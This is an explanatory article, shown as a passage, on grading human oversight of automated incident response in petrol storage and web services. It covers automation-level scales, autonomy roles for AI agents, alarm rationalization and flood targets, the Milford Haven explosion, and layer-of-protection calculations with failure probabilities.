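# Graded human oversight of automated incident response in high-stakes operations

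## What does it mean to grade human oversight of incident response?

Grading human oversight of incident response means deciding in advance how much a person must do when something goes wrong, depending on the incident and the action taken in response. An incident is an unplanned event that degrades or threatens an operation and needs a response, such as a pump failing, a tank overfilling or a website not loading. Engineers have long built machines that respond to some incidents automatically. The simplest automated responder is a circuit that shuts a valve when a reading crosses a limit. The newest is an AI agent, a language model that investigates and acts through software tools over many steps. A machine might only sound an alarm (a signal that calls for a timely response from a person), handle the whole incident alone, or do something in between.

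### Two small incidents, step by step

Petrol is running from a pipeline into a storage tank. The level has passed the mark where filling should have stopped, but there is still room at the top and nothing has spilled. In a data centre, one of several hundred identical copies of a web service has nearly run out of memory. It responds slowly, but the other copies take up the load and few users notice.

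Both incidents need the same five steps. A person or an automated system has to detect the problem, diagnose it, decide what to do, act, and verify that the action worked.

In the tank example, the operator, the person on duty who watches and controls the system, can detect the rising level by following it during the delivery. Machines can detect it too. After an overfilled petrol tank led to the explosion at the Buncefield depot in England in 2005, regulators and industry set up what became the Process Safety Leadership Group (PSLG). Its *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites* describes two automatic warnings, one from the ordinary gauge and another, set at a higher level, from a separate sensor. The next step is to diagnose the cause. A valve may have failed to close, the wrong tank may be receiving the petrol, or the liquid may simply have surged or expanded at the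 end of a normal delivery. Then someone must decide whether to stop the flow or divert it to another tank. PSLG observes that operators occasionally hesitate at this point if a shutdown might bring them criticism later. To act, the operator closes a valve from the control room or walks out to it, or an automatic trip closes it. Finally, a person or a second instrument confirms that the level has stopped rising.

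A tank keeps filling during these steps, so PSLG advises companies to set the distance between warning levels by how long it takes to detect, diagnose and act. A tank 25 metres across that fills at 500 cubic metres an hour rises by about a metre an hour. An operator who needs fifteen minutes to respond therefore needs about 25 centimetres of empty tank above the warning, while a trip needs less.

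For the web service, the operator is an on-call engineer. The engineer might spot the slow copy on a graph, but a program usually detects it first. Google's *Addressing Cascading Failures*, a chapter of its handbook on running large services, describes schedulers that check the health of every copy and restart the unhealthy ones. Diagnosis means finding out whether a recent release, a surge of traffic or a stuck process has used up the memory. The list of possible remedies is often short. Google Cloud lists draining traffic away, rolling back a change, restarting and adding capacity as standard classes of response, and its instructions for carrying one out can include checking that the change worked.

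The automatic versions of both responses skip diagnosis. A high-level trip has no logic for working out why the level rose, and hardly needs any, because more petrol is unwelcome whatever the cause. The cause matters more for a restart, which helps if a server has locked up, but Google advises engineers to identify the source of a spreading failure before they restart anything. Walcer, Guliani and colleagues seem to contradict this in *Lessons Learned from Twenty Years of Site Reliability Engineering*, where they recommend that automation sometimes apply the remedy first and leave the search for the root cause until users are no longer suffering. But they recommend this only when there is a clear signal that a particular failure is under way, in which case the engineer who wrote the rule has in effect already done the diagnosis.

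### Four ways to share the work

People and machines can divide the five steps in many ways, but four arrangements cover most of the choices that matter once a machine can act.

| Arrangement | Rule | At the tank | At the web service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before action | The machine proposes and a person must accept before anything changes | The control system recommends closing the inlet valve; the valve stays open until the operator accepts | Software recommends a restart and waits for the engineer to confirm |
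| Veto | The machine acts unless a person stops it within a set time | The valve will close in two minutes unless the operator cancels | The restart will begin in five minutes unless the engineer cancels |
| Notification after action | The machine acts and then tells a person what it did | A trip closes the valve and sounds an alarm | The scheduler restarts the copy and sends a message |
| End-to-end resolution | The machine detects, diagnoses, acts, checks the result and closes the incident with no human step | The system finds the cause, closes the valve, confirms that the level is steady and closes the record | An AI agent traces the lost memory, restarts the copy, watches it recover and closes the ticket |

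A person can prevent an action under either approval or veto, but the two differ when that person is asleep, busy or out of the room. If nobody responds, a system that requires approval does nothing and the tank keeps filling, while a system subject to veto goes ahead and restarts the service, whether or not that is wise. The choice therefore depends largely on whether it would be worse for the system to do nothing or to act unchecked.

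Real systems sit at several of these points. PSLG allows the higher tank warning either to only alert the operator, who then carries out a documented action, or to trip the valves and pumps automatically. With the automatic trip, PSLG also calls for an alarm that prompts someone to check that the trip succeeded, which is notification after action with the fifth step left to a person. In computing, *How Google SREs Use Gemini CLI to Solve Real-World Outages* (Carlesso, 2026) describes a simulated outage in which an AI tool assists from the first alert to the written review afterwards and keeps a human in the loop. The ordinary automatic restart comes closer to end-to-end resolution than either of these, but it falls short at diagnosis.

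### Where the levels come from

The idea of numbering such arrangements comes from underwater robotics. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a Massachusetts Institute of Technology report (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), reviewed how people remotely control undersea vehicles and their mechanical arms, and how much of that control a computer might take over. Its table of ten levels has remained in use longer than the vehicles.

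In the condensed form that most later writers use, the person does everything at level 1. At level 2 the computer offers a full set of options, at level 3 a short list, and at level 4 a single recommendation. At level 5 it carries out its recommendation if the person approves. At level 6 it gives the person a limited time to veto before it acts. At level 7 it acts and always informs the person afterward. At level 8 it informs the person only on request, and at level 9 only if its program selects the event for reporting. At level 10 it chooses and acts without regard to the person.

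Approval, veto and notification are therefore levels 5, 6 and 7. End-to-end resolution has no level of its own, because the scale covers who chooses an action and who carries it out, but not who noticed the problem or who checked afterwards. For example, a valve controller can operate at level 10 without ever confirming that the valve moved, in which case it has not resolved the incident end to end.

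Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, dealt with much of this by splitting the single ladder into four, one each for information acquisition, information analysis, decision selection and action implementation. Each stage has its own level of automation, from low to high. The first four steps of incident response correspond quite closely to these stages. Verification, which has no stage of its own, amounts to another round of acquiring and analysing information, this time about the result.

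The split matters because a single number for "autonomy" can describe two different systems. Suppose the software at one depot reads the level, works out the cause and names the valve to close, and a person turns the handle. At another depot, a person notices the level, works out the cause and presses a button, and the software runs the whole shutdown sequence. Someone could reasonably call either system half automated, but a false reading may send a competent person to the wrong valve at the first depot, while the weak point at the second is that the person may fail to look at the level.

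Even a tank with only manual valves usually has an automatic gauge, so its operator has already delegated part of detection. That delegation matters in practice, since investigators found a problem with the level monitoring system at Buncefield, and PSLG lists dipping the tank by hand to check the gauge among the operator's tasks. It is useful to describe automation step by step in software too. TonyBai reports in *When AI Generates Code 10× Faster, Who Safeguards System Reliability?* that Google defines its autonomy levels for operations by which steps it has automated.

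Jamieson and Skraaning, who study automation in process control, agree with one of their critics that models like the four-stage model may fail to describe what operators do in complex systems, and that there is a "frustrating discrepancy" between the models' predictions and real-life observations. That is a good reason not to predict performance from a system's level of automation. The model still works well for a more modest purpose, which is to make designers state which step the machine performs.

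### Roles for the user of an AI agent

AI agents have prompted a new round of level-making. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define five levels by the role that remains for the user:

- As an *operator*, the user plans and drives the work and calls on the agent for help. (This is a role towards the software, and a different thing from the person on duty in a control room.)
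- As a *collaborator*, the user shares the planning and the tasks with the agent and can take over its work at any time.
- As a *consultant*, the user gives directions and preferences while the agent leads. The user can ask for changes but may have no way to take over directly.
- As an *approver*, the user hears from the agent only when it is stuck, needs a password or has reached a consequential action.
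- As an *observer*, the user can read the activity logs and press an emergency off-switch, and nothing else.

Feng and colleagues treat the level as a design decision separate from the agent's ability. To illustrate this, they describe one agent, with the same model, tools and request, at all five levels. Designers can require a very capable agent to ask before every step, or let a weak one run unattended on a narrow enough job, so a better model does not by itself determine how much oversight an incident needs.

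The five roles only partly match the four arrangements. The approver role corresponds to approval before action, but only for actions that somebody has marked as consequential. The observer role covers both notification and end-to-end resolution. No role corresponds to a veto over a single action, because the observer's switch stops everything the agent is doing, so an engineer who objects to one restart would have to halt the whole investigation. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (Safin and Balta, 2026) adapts the same five roles for regulated settings, but its observer "monitors and can intervene", which is considerably more power, so anyone relying on the label needs to check what the observer can stop.

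A role also describes a person's relation to an agent over a whole task, while different steps of an incident may call for different levels of oversight. For example, it would be sensible to let an agent read logs and diagnose the memory problem unsupervised, but require approval for the restart.

### A minor incident with a dangerous remedy

Severity is the rank an organisation gives an incident based on the harm the incident is doing or could do. The petrol tank with room to spare and the single slow copy of a web service both rank low, but neither rank measures how much harm the response could do.

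Shutting the tank's inlet valve quickly can stop an overfill, but it also sends a surge of pressure back through the pipeline, because a long column of petrol is still moving towards the valve. PSLG warns that such surges can cause damage upstream and that some valves must therefore close slowly, with extra empty space in the tank to allow for the delay. The COMAH Competent Authority, the British regulator for major-accident sites, had already met this problem. In a draft standard, *Safety Integrity for Overfill Prevention Systems for Bulk Fuel Storage Tanks* (2008), it concluded that overfill prevention should be fully automatic to avoid failures caused by human error. But it exempted existing sites where automatic shutdown might create more serious risks from pressure surge, until engineers had found a practical solution.

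The web service can also face a surge. Many services keep recent answers in a cache, a store in fast memory, and a restart can empty it. Suppose that a request takes one unit of work if the cache holds the answer and ten if it doesn't, and that the cache normally covers 95 per cent of requests. The average request then takes 1.45 units. With an empty cache it takes ten, nearly seven times as much. If one copy out of several hundred restarts, the rest can handle the extra work. If a script restarts all of them together to clear a minor memory fault, the service may be unable to carry its normal load. The incident and the command are the same in both cases, but the action's reach, meaning how much of the system a single wrong action can affect, is different. Google therefore advises engineers to try a restart on a small part of the service first, and to proceed slowly.

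Google learned some of this from a fifteen-minute global YouTube outage in 2016. Walcer and colleagues recount that engineers tried a risky procedure for shedding load, which did not fix the outage and instead set off a cascading failure. They concluded that the riskiness of a remedy should scale with the severity of the outage. A remedy that would be reckless for one slow server can be justified when the whole service is down.

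Safin and Balta treat reversibility, which is whether and at what cost someone can undo an action, as a property of the action itself, regardless of who authorises it. A fast valve closure causes the same pressure surge whether an operator approves it or a trip circuit triggers it. Human approval adds a chance to catch a mistake beforehand, but it does not change the action's effects. A rule that lets a machine handle "all low-severity incidents" alone is therefore incomplete, because it limits which problems the machine may work on but not what it may do about them.

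## How do alarm standards decide what reaches a person?

A plant's control system can compare thousands of readings with their limits every second, and it could sound an alarm for any of them. Alarm standards give companies a method for choosing the few that should interrupt the operator. Companies had less need of a method when each alarm was a lamp behind a labelled window on a panel. Each window cost money, so engineers installed few and thought about each one. Then software replaced the panels and alarms became almost free. Greg McMillan, a retired control engineer, recalls in Control Global's *Alarm management is more than just rationalization* that control rooms went from 60 alarms to 6,000. Siemens' *Setting a new standard in alarm management* (2021) explains part of the increase. A single instrument can come with six or more alarms, and too many projects switch them all on at default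 limits of 10, 20, 80 and 90 per cent of the range, so an alarm sounds when a tank is 80 per cent full whether or not that matters.

### Three documents and one definition

The oldest of the three main documents is EEMUA 191, a guide that the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users' Association (EEMUA) first issued in 1999. Users of alarm systems wrote it, with input from the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator. In 2009 the International Society of Automation (ISA) issued a formal standard, ISA-18.2, and in 2014 the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) adapted it for worldwide use as IEC 62682.

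ISA used the IEC text as the starting point for the second edition of ISA-18.2, *Management of Alarm Systems for the Process Industries* (2016). The IEC then drew on that edition for the second edition of IEC 62682, *Management of alarm systems for the process industries* (2022), which made only minor technical changes. The fourth edition of EEMUA 191, *Alarm Systems* (2024), came out late that year. According to Plant & Works Engineering's *Good practice for all aspects of industrial alarm systems* (2024), the new edition aligned its terms with the latest standards and added material on remote sites. The three documents therefore agree on most points and differ mainly in status. The two standards mark mandatory requirements with the word "shall", while EEMUA 191 is guidance, with checklists and worked methods. Siemens reports that American regulators and insurers treat ISA-18.2 as the minimum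 practice they expect.

This section uses the 2016 edition of ISA-18.2, the most recent one with a confirmed date. It is unclear whether a third edition has appeared. ISA planned to start work on one in 2023. The American National Standards Institute's shop now marks the 2016 edition as "historical" but lists no successor, and a Norwegian catalogue mentions a new ISA edition without giving a date. Intertek, another seller, still lists the 2016 edition as the latest.

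### What counts as an alarm

ISA's *Alarm Monitoring, Assessment, and Audit* (2022) repeats the standard's one-sentence definition of an alarm. *Alarm Management*, by the industrial safety systems consultancy exida, breaks that definition into four clauses, and a candidate alarm has to satisfy all of them.

An alarm is first an "audible and/or visible means of indicating" something, so the word refers to the signal, not the limit that triggers it. A control system can compare a tank's level with a limit and then close a valve or write a line in a log, but exida points out that neither action is an alarm.

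The signal must also go "to the operator". A reminder to a technician that a gauge is due for calibration, or a weekly figure that only a manager needs, may be useful but belongs somewhere other than the alarm screen.

The signal must also concern "an equipment malfunction, process deviation, or abnormal condition". A pump that has stopped because the delivery is over is in a normal state, so it should not trigger an alarm. Yet Siemens reports that in many control rooms, more than half of the alarms that stay lit are for motors that are simply not running.

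The last clause, "requiring a timely response", excludes the most signals. The operator must have a defined action to take, and taking it promptly must matter. If ignoring a signal would have no bad consequences, the company should not configure it as an alarm.

A condition that fails one of these tests can still be worth recording or acting on. EEMUA has separate categories for alerts, which an operator can look at when there is time; prompts for a step in a procedure; and events. At a petrol depot, the software might log the start of a delivery as an event and prompt the operator to confirm which tank should receive it. Ordinary level control can correct a small deviation automatically. The company can drop a signal that serves none of these purposes.

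Under this rule, an automatic trip sometimes needs no alarm, Nick Sands, who co-chaired the ISA committee, tells Control Global. If the trip has made the plant safe and there is nothing more the operator can prevent, he says, a message is enough. The fuel-storage guidance described earlier does call for an alarm after a trip, but there the operator still has to check that the trip worked. Sands reserves the highest priority for a trip that fails, such as a valve that was told to close and did not. He was once present when a safety system failed in this way, and by luck there was time to shut another valve.

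### Rationalizing one alarm

In rationalization, a team tests each candidate alarm against the definition and records why it should be an alarm. *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021), from the Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE) Safety Centre, recommends a facilitator and experts from several disciplines, and stresses the value of hearing from operators.

The petrol tank from the previous section is 25 metres across and fills at 500 cubic metres an hour, so its level rises by about 1.7 centimetres a minute. Suppose an automatic trip stops the delivery at 15 metres, and the team is considering a high-level alarm somewhere below that.

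The team starts with the possible causes. A delivery may have run too long, a valve may have stuck open, or someone may have routed petrol to the wrong tank. The record should also describe how the operator can confirm the alarm, for example by checking a second gauge.

Then the team writes down the consequence of doing nothing. Sands says that rationalization should consider only what the operator can prevent. Assuming the trip works, ignoring this alarm leads to a trip, which interrupts the delivery and perhaps causes a pressure surge in the pipeline. The team therefore records those consequences rather than an overflow and an explosion. At a tank with no trip, ignoring the alarm would lead to an overflow.

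When the alarm sounds, the operator diverts the flow or closes the inlet valve. The team estimates that an operator needs up to 15 minutes to notice the alarm, find the cause and start closing the valve. The valve has to close slowly, which takes another five minutes. The alarm must therefore sound at least 20 minutes before the trip, when the level is 34 centimetres below it. The team adds a margin and chooses a setpoint of 14.5 metres, from which the level takes about 29 minutes to reach the trip. Subtracting the five minutes for the valve leaves an allowable response time of about 24 minutes, the longest the operator can wait before acting and still prevent the consequence.

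A lower setpoint would give the operator more time, but Sands warns that an alarm too close to the normal operating range will be triggered by noise and unimportant conditions. In its principles of alarm management, HSE addresses the other side of this trade-off by asking companies to leave operators enough time to carry out the defined response.

An alarm's priority depends on both severity and urgency. Sands describes a matrix that combines consequences, from minor to catastrophic, with response times, from under three minutes to over 30 minutes. This alarm would probably rank low because the operator has 24 minutes to respond and only a trip to prevent. Without the trip, the same alarm would rank high. The low rank therefore depends on the trip working, so if technicians take it out of service for a week, somebody needs to raise the alarm's priority for that week.

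Finally, the team assigns a class, which groups alarms by how the company must manage them. A class can set rules for training, testing or reporting, but it usually makes no difference to the operator when the alarm sounds. The standards also allow a class of "highly managed alarms", with stricter requirements for testing and refresher training.

Rockwell Automation's *Alarm Rationalization and Implementation* uses a slightly different order, setting the limit after the priority. A team may have to go through the steps twice, because moving the limit changes the time available to respond, which affects the priority. Operators can use the finished record long after the meeting. exida's *Alarm Response Procedures* describes control systems that show an alarm's causes, consequence, action and allowable response time with a single click, so that a new operator on a night shift can see what the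 most experienced colleagues would do.

### The response minute by minute

IEC draws the life of an alarm as a timeline. For the tank, it could run like this.

At 02:00 the level passes 14.5 metres and the alarm sounds. It is now active and unacknowledged. At 02:02 the operator presses a button to acknowledge it, which silences the sound but leaves the light on. The operator checks the second gauge, finds that the delivery has overrun and starts closing the valve at 02:15. The valve is shut by 02:20, with the level at no more than 14.84 metres. The operator could have waited until about 02:24 to start closing the valve. After that, the level would have reached the trip at about 02:29, before the valve was shut, if the flow had barely slackened while the valve was closing.

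The alarm is still lit at 02:20 because the level is still above the setpoint. It clears only after somebody draws out enough petrol for the level to fall past the deadband, a gap below the setpoint that stops small waves from switching the alarm on and off. For level alarms, Siemens gives a starting deadband of 5 per cent of the instrument's range. That is 80 centimetres on a 16-metre gauge, so the light would go out at 13.7 metres. Siemens also gives a starting delay of 60 seconds, during which the level must stay above the limit before the alarm sounds. The delay would filter out brief splashes but use up one of the operator's 24 minutes.

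### How many alarms can one person handle?

Even if every alarm in a plant passed this review, the operator could still receive too many at once, so the standards also set targets for the whole system. The IChemE Safety Centre has collected these targets and adds that they suit large plants with a central control room and may need adjusting elsewhere.

| Measure, for one operator's console | Target | Poor |
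|---|---|---|
| Average alarms per ten minutes | About 1 | More than 2 |
| Highest number in any ten minutes | 10 or fewer | More than 20 |
| Share of time in flood | Under 1% | Over 2.5% |
| Alarms lit for a long period, such as 24 hours | Under 5 (ISA and IEC) or under 10 (EEMUA) | More than 20 |
| Priorities of the alarms that sound | About 80% low, 15% medium, 5% high | A large departure from these shares |

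An average of one alarm in ten minutes comes to 144 a day, of which about seven should have high priority. The centre rates any average above two in ten minutes, or 288 a day, as no better than poor. A flood begins when more than ten alarms arrive in ten minutes and ends when the rate drops below five in ten minutes.

These targets depend on an estimate of how long it takes to deal with an alarm. The centre expects an operator to need ten minutes on average to evaluate the situation, correct it and see the reading start to return to normal. *Alarm information in fault diagnosis* gives some idea of where the time goes. It used interviews, questionnaires and observations to identify six stages in which operators observe an alarm, accept it, analyse it, investigate, correct the fault and monitor the result.

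An operator who needs the full ten minutes for each alarm and receives one every ten minutes would always be busy, and a backlog would build up because alarms arrive unevenly. The target makes sense only if the operator spends much of the ten minutes waiting for the plant to respond and can start on something else meanwhile. At ten alarms in ten minutes, the operator has one minute for each. According to the trade magazine Chemical Engineering, this is possible only for short periods and only if the alarms are simple.

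Alarm floods are far more common than they would be if alarms arrived independently, because a single failure disturbs many readings. If independent alarms averaged one per ten minutes, the chance of more than ten in a given ten minutes would be about one in a hundred million. Siemens gives the example of a distillation column, a tower that separates liquids by their boiling points, which can produce tens to hundreds of alarms when it goes wrong. A plant can therefore meet its target for the average alarm rate all year and still overwhelm its operator during a single failure. The IChemE Safety Centre similarly observes that operators hardly need alarms while a plant is stable, and that most alarm systems fail during an upset.

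### Milford Haven, 1994

The standard example of an alarm flood is the explosion at the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales on 24 July 1994. An electrical storm had disturbed the refinery that morning, and operators spent about five hours trying to bring it under control. HSE's investigators found that two operators faced 275 alarms in the 11 minutes before the explosion.

That is one alarm every 2.4 seconds. Even if the two operators had split the alarms evenly, each would have received 125 in ten minutes, more than twelve times the threshold for a flood. Just pressing the button to acknowledge them would have taken much of that time. Siemens reports that the operators gave up on the alarm system as "more of a hindrance than a help".

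The operators missed that a vessel was filling with liquid that had no way out. A control valve on its outlet was shut, but the control system indicated that it was open, according to HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*. The operators kept pumping in flammable liquid until it overflowed into the flare system, which burns off waste gas and could not cope with so much liquid. A pipe broke, and the escaping hydrocarbons exploded.

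With fewer alarms, the operators would still have seen the false valve reading, but they would have had time to doubt it. The displays would not have helped them much, since HSE found that they gave no proper overview of the process. HSE also criticised poor maintenance and a plant modification whose consequences nobody had assessed. It concluded that staff had tried to keep the unit running when they should have shut it down, a mistake that reflects poor judgement as much as poor information.

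The accident also exposes a weakness in the modern target that allows alarm floods for up to 1 per cent of the time. Even if all five hours had counted as a flood, they would have made up only 0.7 per cent of that July. The separate limit on the highest number of alarms in any ten minutes would have caught the problem, but a company that reports only the share of time in flood could miss it.

### When software hides alarms

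Companies can lower the everyday alarm rate with routine changes to alarm settings. Siemens cites a study by the Abnormal Situation Management Consortium, an industry group, in which short delays before alarms sounded or cleared and other settings changes cut the load on operators by 45 to 90 per cent. Alarm floods are harder to reduce because many of the alarms in them are true. When a pump trips, the flow downstream really is low, but an operator who already knows about the pump gains nothing from a second alarm about the flow.

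The standards therefore let a control system hold back alarms, which they call suppression. In suppression by design, engineers write logic that does this automatically. One common form, state-based alarming, changes the alarms according to what the plant is doing. It can hide the low-flow alarm after a pump trip, or silence all the alarms from a unit that operators have shut down. During the collapse of a distillation column, it can hide all but the most significant alarms. *Applying Alarm Management* (Alford, 2019) describes similar methods that automatically change an alarm's settings as the process moves between states. EEMUA also covers automatic load shedding, which reduces the number of alarms on display when there are too many.

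These are early cases of software filtering what people see. In the four-stage model of automation described earlier, the software has taken over part of the analysis of information, even if a person still makes every decision about valves and pumps. Engineers approve a rule in advance, and the software then uses it to hide alarms without anyone approving each one.

A sensible rule can go wrong if it misjudges the state of the plant. Suppose the petrol tank stands at 14.84 metres for a week after its overrun delivery. The high-level alarm stays lit all week, and an engineer might reasonably suppress it whenever the tank is not receiving petrol. If the software relies on the delivery schedule to determine this, and someone routes another tank's delivery to this one by mistake, the level starts to rise while the software hides the alarm that would have revealed the error. The trip is about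 nine minutes away. Using measured flow into the tank would be safer, though a faulty flow meter could also cause the software to hide the alarm.

EEMUA includes an example of a hazard study in which a team reviews the plant's operating modes and then the alarms that the suppression logic would suppress. IEC sets requirements for displays that show operators which alarms the software has suppressed. These displays are useful on a quiet shift, but few operators would have time to check a second list during an alarm flood.

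Operators can suppress a nuisance alarm themselves for a limited time, which is called shelving. The software brings the alarm back when the time runs out, and it must list all shelved alarms. Siemens' control system lets the operator record a reason. The IEC standard has separate provisions for shelving highly managed alarms and for reviewing alarms at shift handover. It also has companies monitor for unauthorised suppression.

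Sands still considers shelving dangerous when operators are untrained. An operator may shelve an alarm for a whole eight-hour shift, and then it never appears on that shift's summary. When Sands asked the people on a course how many used shelving, about 80 per cent raised their hands. Only a few had received any training in it. The standards provide a different procedure for broken instruments, which takes the alarm out of service until technicians have repaired the instrument. Sands wants operators to know when the repair will be finished.

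### Permission to act has to come from elsewhere

An alarm review can conclude that the operator need not respond to a condition because a machine already deals with it, but the review does not establish that the machine deals with it well enough. IEC describes the main function of an alarm system as notifying operators and supporting their response. Its standard covers alarms from a safety instrumented system, the separate sensors, logic and valves that automatically bring a plant to a safe state, but leaves the design of that system to other standards. Even where a company counts an alarm towards its protection against a major accident, HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* requires the response to come from an operator.

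A decision that an event needs no human response should not be treated as permission to automate the response. A company that runs a web service could use alarm rationalization to decide that nobody should be woken when one of the service's several hundred copies runs short of memory. It would need separate evidence that software can restart the copy safely and will call someone if the restart fails.

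The method is more decisive when it shows that a person would be too slow. If the same depot accepted petrol at 1,500 cubic metres an hour, the level would climb the half metre from alarm to trip in less than ten minutes, but the operator and the valve together need 20. The company could lower the setpoint, but it would then have to keep about 500 cubic metres of the tank empty below the trip. It could also fill more slowly or install a faster valve. If none of these options is acceptable, the company cannot rely on an alarm and needs protection that acts without the operator.

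## When does a process plant act without waiting for its operator?

A process plant acts without waiting for its operator when a person would be too slow, or would fail too often for the harm at stake. An operator would have been too slow at the depot that wanted to fill its tank at 1,500 cubic metres an hour. A depot that fills slowly may still need an automatic trip, because an operator with enough time can still miss an alarm. A company can accept an operator who misses one alarm in ten if the result is a damaged pump, but not if it is an explosion. To decide what a hazard needs, engineers list the safeguards against it, estimate how often each one fails and compare the result with a target.

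### Four layers around a tank

A layer of protection is a safeguard that can stop an accident sequence independently of the other safeguards. *Saved by the Bell* (exida, 2009), a paper on alarms as a safety measure, describes the usual order in which the layers act.

Normal control is the innermost layer. At the petrol tank, it consists of the gauge, the control system and the operator's routine of stopping the delivery at the planned level. If that fails, an alarm sounds and the operator responds. If the level still rises, the automatic trip, a safety instrumented system, takes over.

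Relief and containment are the last layers of protection. A pressurised vessel has a relief valve, which opens mechanically when the pressure gets too high. A petrol tank at atmospheric pressure relies more on its bund, a wall that holds spilled liquid. The bund protects against pollution but not against an explosion because, as PSLG points out, it can keep petrol out of the ground but cannot prevent a cloud of vapour from forming above the spill.

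To count as a layer, a safeguard must also detect the danger, determine what to do and act in time. A high-level sensor with a siren is therefore only part of a layer, and so is a written procedure, which cannot detect anything or close a valve. PSLG also requires each layer to be independent of the others and of whatever started the trouble, and it expects the company to keep checking that each layer works.

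### How often a safeguard fails

The probability of failure on demand (PFD) is the chance that a safeguard does not work when it is needed. A trip with a PFD of 0.01 fails one in every hundred times it is needed. Engineers also use the inverse, the risk-reduction factor, which for this trip is 100. Both figures suit safeguards that have to act about once a year or less. For systems that act more often or continuously, engineers use the number of dangerous failures per hour instead.

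Two international standards, IEC 61508 for electronic safety systems in general and IEC 61511 for process plants, group safety instrumented functions into four safety integrity levels (SILs) by their probability of failure on demand (PFD). SIL 1 covers PFDs from 0.1 down to 0.01, SIL 2 covers 0.01 to 0.001, and the ranges for SIL 3 and SIL 4 are each ten times lower than the one before. Higher levels also have stricter requirements for design, software and testing, so better hardware alone is not enough to reach them.

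Testing matters because a trip can be broken for months without anybody noticing. If faults that disable a trip arise at a rate of 0.02 a year and technicians test it once a year, a fault lies hidden for six months on average. The trip is then out of action about 1 per cent of the time, so its probability of failure on demand (PFD) is about 0.01. If the technicians skip every second test, the PFD of the same equipment doubles.

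### How much credit an operator gets

Operators also have a probability of failure on demand (PFD). HSE's *Control systems* gives 0.1 as the typical chance that an operator in a well-designed system fails to take the correct action. A company that takes exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training, and regularly reviews all three, may be able to claim 0.01, but no lower.

HSE divides the alarms that companies count towards preventing a major accident into two classes, according to how much risk reduction the company claims. An alarm claimed to reduce risk by a factor of up to ten is a "low integrity safety instrumented alarm function", one kind of highly managed alarm. If the company claims a factor of more than ten, HSE treats the alarm, the operator and the valve together as a safety instrumented system that has to meet IEC 61511. PSLG adds that a specialist then needs to assess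 how likely the operator is to fail at observing, diagnosing, planning and acting.

The sources disagree on how high a SIL that chain can reach with a well-trained operator. HSE's older text allows for alarm systems at SIL 1 or SIL 2, and exida lists a "drilled response" with a PFD of 0.01 under SIL 2. PSLG, following EEMUA, rules out SIL 2 for any function that includes an operator's response. The disagreement has little practical effect, because HSE's limit of 0.01 is at the boundary between SIL 1 and SIL 2, and exida notes that plants rarely achieve a drilled response.

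A company would also struggle to prove such a figure. To be 95 per cent confident that operators fail less than one time in ten, it needs 29 drills in a row without a failure. For less than one time in a hundred, it needs 299, which would take a crew of twenty 15 years if each person practised once a year. People who know a drill is coming also probably do better than they would without warning.

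Even 0.1 may be too generous. exida uses 0.2 in a sample calculation and notes that the most important alarms tend to arrive during a major upset, when the operator has many others to deal with. Bridges, Dowell and Massello (2026), in *Human Response IPLs and Human Error Prevention IPLs (beyond administrative controls)*, have more confidence in operators. They argue that many companies are prejudiced against relying on people, and that a person can recognise a false alarm and avoid a needless shutdown. But they accept 0.1 without further calculation only if the operator has at least 15 minutes and explicit instructions, can respond alone and can see whether the action has worked.

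If an automatic trip does not comply with IEC 61511, PSLG allows it a risk-reduction factor of no more than ten, the same as an ordinary alarm that a person responds to. Automating the response does not by itself justify a higher factor, because the extra credit comes from the design work and testing that the standard requires.

### A worked calculation

Layer-of-protection analysis starts with an initiating event, the failure that would lead to an accident if nothing stopped it, and multiplies the event's frequency by the PFD of each layer.

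Suppose that the tank's ordinary gauge fails during a delivery once in ten years, or 0.1 times a year, and the filling continues. A separate sensor sounds an alarm, and the operator fails to stop the flow one time in ten. An automatic trip with its own sensor and valve fails one time in a hundred. The frequency of an overflow is then

0.1 per year × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001 per year,

or once in 10,000 years. If the company has set a target of 0.00001 a year, once in 100,000 years, the tank needs ten times more protection.

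Adding a second alarm would meet the target only if the operator missed no more than one in ten of the second alarms. But the second alarm matters only when the operator has already failed to deal with the first. The operator may have left the room, may be handling an emergency elsewhere in the plant, or may have decided that the sensor is wrong. Most of these reasons still apply when another alarm sounds two minutes later. If the operator misses the second alarm in half of those cases, the frequency falls only to 0.00005 a year, five times the target. PSLG's simple method gives the second alarm no credit at all, because it does not separately credit layers that share a component, and both alarms depend on the same operator.

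Sending the second alarm to a colleague has limited benefit. PSLG warns that people who check each other's work tend to assume an experienced colleague is right, while the person being checked may take less care. A checker can also confirm that a valve is closed without noticing that it is the wrong valve.

A better trip closes the gap. If its PFD falls from 0.01 to 0.001, the overflow frequency falls to 0.00001 a year. The company could achieve this by testing the trip every five weeks instead of every year, or it could install a second complete trip. If the two trips failed independently, the chance of finding both out of action would be slightly over 0.0001. In practice, some faults, such as a bad batch of parts or a technician's repeated mistake, will disable both. If one fault in twenty does so, their combined PFD is about 0.0006, which still meets the target. HSE recommends different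 technologies for different protective systems because of these shared faults.

Independence matters just as much between different kinds of layer. Suppose the operator and the trip both have to close the same valve, and that valve sticks on one demand in 200. The two layers together then fail on at least 0.5 per cent of demands, however alert the operator is. This is five times the 0.1 per cent calculated by multiplying their separate failure rates.

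The cause of the initiating event can also disqualify a layer of protection. If the delivery overran because the operator forgot to stop it, PSLG's simplest rule is to assume that the same operator will not respond correctly to the alarm either. Bridges and colleagues explain that whatever caused the mistake, such as fatigue, distraction or a faulty instruction, is probably still present. Without credit for the operator's response, the result is 0.1 × 0.01, or 0.001 a year, a hundred times the target.

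The frequency of the initiating event deserves as much scrutiny as the PFDs. In PSLG's example, a person who gets a weekly task wrong one time in a hundred makes an error about once every two years. A depot with weekly deliveries that assumed one error every ten years would be assuming that its operators were five times more reliable.

### How much time must the operator have?

An alarm cannot count as a protection layer if nobody has time to respond to it. The process industries have no single minimum response time, and the published figures differ partly because they measure slightly different things.

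Bridges and colleagues want an allowable response time of more than five minutes if the operator can do everything from the control room, and more than ten if someone has to investigate in the plant. Below 15 minutes, a company has to support a claimed probability of failure on demand (PFD) of 0.1 with a calculation or its own data. For the same PFD, exida requires more than 20 minutes to carry out the shutdown. It also mentions a company that gives an alarm no credit if the accident could follow within ten minutes of the initiating event.

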